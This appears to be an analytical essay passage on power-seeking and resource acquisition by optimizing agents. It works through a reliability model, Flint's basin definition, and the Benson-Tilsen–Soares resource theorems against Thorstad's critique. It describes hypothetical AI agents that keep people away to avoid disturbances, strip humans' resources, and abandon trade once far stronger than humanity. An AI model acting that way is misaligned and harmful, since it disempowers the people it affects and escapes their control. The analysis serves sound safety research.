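The following model comes from none of the papers. A system is either in its target set or out of it. At each step, disturbances knock it out with probability $\varepsilon$ if it is in, and it returns with probability $r$ if it is out. Over a long period, departures and returns must balance. If $p$ is the share of time the system spends in its target set, then $p\varepsilon = (1-p)r$, which gives

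$$p = \frac{r}{r+\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a system with $r = 0.1$ spends about 0.909 of its time in the target set. The share rises to 0.980 at $r = 0.5$ and 0.990 at $r = 1$. All three versions meet Flint's definition, since each tends to return to the target set after a disturbance. The definition doesn't require the first version to raise its own $r$ to 0.5.

Suppose a spare motor would raise $r$. A system that chooses its actions to maximize $p$ then has a reason to acquire one. The tie among policies that are certain to reach the target and stay there doesn't arise here, because $p$ is below 1 as long as $\varepsilon$ is above zero, and a maximizer could still gain something. A system with a small, fixed target can therefore have an unlimited use for resources if it maximizes reliability.

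Selection can have a similar effect even if no system chooses anything. If a manufacturer keeps copying whichever machines spend the most time in their target sets, later machines will tend to have a higher $r$. They will acquire things for themselves only if doing so raised $r$ while the manufacturer was testing them. The manufacturer could also raise $r$ by fitting a better motor at the factory, which would make the machines more robust without giving them any tendency to acquire things.

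The share depends only on the ratio of $r$ to $\varepsilon$, so halving the rate of disturbances helps as much as doubling the rate of recovery. Starting from $r = 0.1$, either change raises the share to about 0.952. But $r$ is a probability, so a maximizer that already recovers in a single step ($r = 1$) can raise the share only by preventing disturbances. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to 0.001 would raise it from 0.990 to 0.999. If people cause some of the disturbances, the maximizer has a reason to keep people away.

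Costs can stop this process. Suppose that maintaining a recovery rate of $r$ costs $cr$ per step, measured in the same units as $p$. The system then maximizes $r/(r+\varepsilon) - cr$, and the best recovery rate, if it lies between 0 and 1, is

$$r^* = \sqrt{\varepsilon/c} - \varepsilon$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $c = 0.04$, the best rate is 0.49 and the share is 0.98. Above that rate, the added cost exceeds the benefit of faster recovery. If disturbances were a hundred times rarer, the best rate would be only about 0.05. The cost has to recur, because a one-off cost has no effect on a long-run average. A system that only needs to be in its target set 95% of the time can stop at $r = 0.19$ even if resources are free.

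### Thermostats and black holes

A thermostat can't get itself a larger boiler or more oil, whatever its dial setting. If someone leaves a window open on a freezing night, the burner runs continuously and the room may still stay too cold. In the model, the thermostat's $r$ depends on what the installer fitted.

A black hole, by contrast, grows without choosing anything. Flint accepted that a galaxy with a large black hole could be an optimizing system, and added that a large planet near several smaller ones would also qualify if the smaller ones eventually collapsed into it. A black hole's radius is proportional to its mass, so it doubles in radius when it absorbs its own mass in gas and stars. This growth helps it absorb more, which resembles the accumulation that people worry about in AI.

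But as Flint noted, a black hole doesn't respond in any meaningful way to hurdles. A star in a stable orbit stays there, however much mass the black hole would gain from it. More mass in the black hole is also the target itself, not a means to some other result. Omohundro and Bostrom were concerned with agents that acquire resources because the resources help with something else, and the black hole is not evidence for or against that. People in a spaceship are safe from a black hole while they stay in a stable orbit, but an agent that had a use for their ship could come and get it.

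### Goals with no target set

The reader who brought up the off switch also described someone whose goal is to travel as fast as possible. No set of states can serve as the target, because whatever speed the person reaches, they will try to go faster. Flint agreed that his definition can't handle a goal of moving in some direction with no final target state.

A rocket shows how much this matters for resources. At speeds far below that of light, and ignoring gravity and air resistance, a rocket that burns all its fuel gains a speed of

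$$v = v_e \ln\frac{m_0}{m_1}$$

where $v_e$ is the speed of its exhaust, $m_0$ is its mass with fuel and $m_1$ its mass without. Suppose the exhaust leaves at 3 km per second. To gain 6 km per second, the rocket must start with about 7.4 times its empty mass, and any fuel beyond that is unnecessary. If the goal is to go as fast as possible, doubling the ratio adds about 2.1 km per second, and doubling it again adds the same amount. There is no point at which more fuel stops being useful, though each doubling takes twice as much fuel as the one before, so a recurring cost could still make the rocket's owner stop.

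A threshold such as "faster than 6 km per second" would turn this goal into a target set. The rocket would then count as part of an optimizing system, but the description would be the same whether it stopped accelerating just above 6 or carried on to 20. Another participant in the discussion wanted to describe an agent that maximizes the number of dogs without requiring it to reliably reach the largest possible number rather than one fewer. A threshold allows that, but again leaves out what the agent does once it has enough dogs.

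So the basin-of-attraction definition fits thermostats and builders with a blueprint better than systems with open-ended goals, which most favour expansion. Many optimizing systems acquire few resources, but this offers little reassurance about those with open-ended goals, which might behave quite differently.

### Regions and cheap lunches

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) includes resources in the model directly instead of inferring their value from permutations of rewards. The model divides the universe into regions. At each step, an agent allocates its resources among the regions and takes an action in each one. The resources allocated to a region determine which actions are available there, and those actions can consume or produce resources. Resources include matter and energy, but also things like technologies, which make certain actions possible.

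The agent assigns a utility to the final state of each region and adds them up:

$$U(s) = \sum_i U_i(s_i)$$

The agent then follows whichever feasible strategy gives the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if $U_i$ is the same for every state the region could be in, and it acts there only to affect other regions.

The central idea is a "cheap lunch", a plan for one region that returns at every step the resources it uses and at some point produces something extra. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of solar panels, which fit the formal definition only loosely because they take energy to make and return it later. A cheap lunch is compatible with a strategy for the other regions if it needs only resources that the strategy leaves unused.

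Theorem 1 of "Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" applies to an agent that is indifferent to a region. If a cheap lunch there is compatible with one of the agent's optimal strategies, then at least one optimal strategy extracts resources from the region. The result is weak because other optimal strategies may leave the region alone.

Theorem 2 is stronger. Let $u$ be the highest utility the agent can get from the other regions without any resources from this one. If a compatible cheap lunch would provide the resources for a strategy worth more than $u$, then every optimal strategy extracts resources from the region. Since the agent is indifferent to the region, what happens there doesn't affect the region's contribution to total utility. A strategy that takes nothing from the region can't get more than $u$ from the others, so taking the lunch is better.

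Theorem 3 covers an agent that does care about the region. If the best and worst states of the region differ in utility by $\Delta$, the agent still takes resources from it whenever they enable a strategy worth more than $u + \Delta$ elsewhere. Suppose the agent can get $u = 10$ from the other regions without this one's resources and 14 with them. If $\Delta$ is 3, the agent takes them, because 14 is more than 13. If $\Delta$ is 5, the theorem doesn't determine whether the agent takes them. It still may, since taking them might lower its utility from the region by much less than 5.

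Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with the "Bit Universe", in which each region is a row of cells marked 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can spend one unit to change a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. Its utility is the number of 1s, weighted by region. Suppose there are two regions of four cells, all 0, and the agent cares only about the first. If it leaves the second region alone, it can turn only two cells in the first into 1s, by burning the other two. If it burns all four cells in the second region, it can turn all four cells in the first into 1s.

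If people live in the second region, giving it a positive weight doesn't necessarily help them, because the agent then turns some of the region's cells into 1s and may burn others, whatever the people would have preferred. The agent has no reason to change the region if it already consists entirely of 1s and has the highest weight, so Benson-Tilsen and Soares slightly overstate their result when they conclude that the agent never leaves the region alone, whatever its values.

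### What the resource model assumes

These theorems assume an agent that maximizes, a region it cares little about, and resources there that would improve its results elsewhere. They don't require a distribution over goals or a symmetrical environment. Thorstad's objection to permuted values doesn't apply to them, because they concern what an agent does with its actual utility function.

A basin definition often supplies something like the indifference. The target "ball at the bottom of the valley" leaves the rest of the valley unspecified, so a robot whose utility $u$ is 1 when the ball is at the bottom and 0 otherwise is indifferent to everything else. But if the robot can already get the ball there, $u$ is 1 and extra resources can't raise it. Theorem 2 doesn't apply, and theorem 1 only permits the robot to strip the valley. Extra resources can't make the robot more reliable either, because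 actions in the model always have the same results. Theorem 2 applies to a goal of this kind only if the robot can't reach the target without the extra resources. For an open-ended goal such as making paperclips, it applies whenever more resources would allow more paperclips.

The model also favors resource acquisition because only the final state counts and the agent decides when to stop, so a long detour to gather resources doesn't reduce its utility. Thorstad's 2024 account of the model adds up utility over time, which would make delay matter. The model assumes, too, that regions affect one another only through the agent's resources. If a real agent burned a forest for energy, the smoke might drift into a region it cared about.

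Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that no realistic agent can literally maximize expected utility. They think a powerful system that approximates this would probably strip the same regions of resources if it could work out how, but their model can't predict when a limited system would start. Their agent also stands outside the universe it acts on, which makes self-preservation awkward to represent. One can stipulate that the agent loses its useful actions if certain regions enter certain states, but they call such devices ad hoc. The theorems are therefore mainly about resources and add little to the results on shutdown.

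### From keeping options open to taking from others

Thorstad accuses the power-seeking theorems of "premise shifting", meaning that they establish a different claim from the one the argument for catastrophe depends on. That claim is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things so far that they would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Turner and colleagues' theorems are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. A tendency to avoid shutdown matters if a system is already trying to disempower people and someone proposes to switch it off, but it isn't a reason to expect the system to try to disempower them in the first place.

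Turner and colleagues' conjecture about accumulating resources would help fill the gap, and Thorstad considers two arguments for it. The first is that an agent needs resources to keep its options open, and needs to stop people from using their own resources to close those options. He replies that an agent can value its options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe, and cites Gallow's doubts that removing people would preserve options at all. The second is that the theorems already show that agents seek power. But POWER measures only how well placed an agent is to achieve its goals, and an agent might want to be well placed to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

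The best reply comes from the resource model. An agent can disempower people without aiming to. If it cares little about the region where people live and has a use for the resources there, taking them is part of its best plan. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reject other writers' argument that resources are so plentiful that powerful machines would leave humanity alone, because the agent can take the resources elsewhere and those on Earth as well. An argument that it would leave Earth alone would have to show that stripping Earth uses more resources than it yields. They cite estimates that each square metre of land receives about $10^7$ joules of sunlight a day and holds about $10^8$ joules in living matter, roughly ten days' worth of sunlight. Similarly, they argue that an agent will trade with people as long as it gains more from trade than from force, which may stop being true if it becomes much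 stronger than humanity as a whole.

This reply connects usefulness with taking things from others, which the theorems about options don't. It works only if the agent still has a use for more energy after collecting what is easier to get. That is plausible for an agent with an open-ended goal, or one that maximizes reliability with no recurring penalty, but not for one that has already secured everything it needs. Taking other people's resources must also use up few of the agent's own, even when people defend them.

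Thorstad thinks the result about indifference is predictable without a theorem. His example is that he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them up every morning. For agents that do care, he points out that someone has to choose the weight on the human region. Designers would presumably make it large, and the agent would then move resources into the region instead of out of it. He also suggests limiting how much utility an agent can gain, making it averse to risk, or giving it moral constraints that it won't trade away.

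A large weight on the human region isn't enough to make the outcome good for the people there. In the Bit Universe, an agent that cares intensely about that region will fill it with 1s, which is good for them only if they want 1s. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect designers to struggle to match an agent's values to what people want, because human preferences are complicated. Thorstad correctly answers that their theorems don't support this claim. The claim is about how well people can specify or train a system's values, so the evidence for it has to come from building and training such systems.
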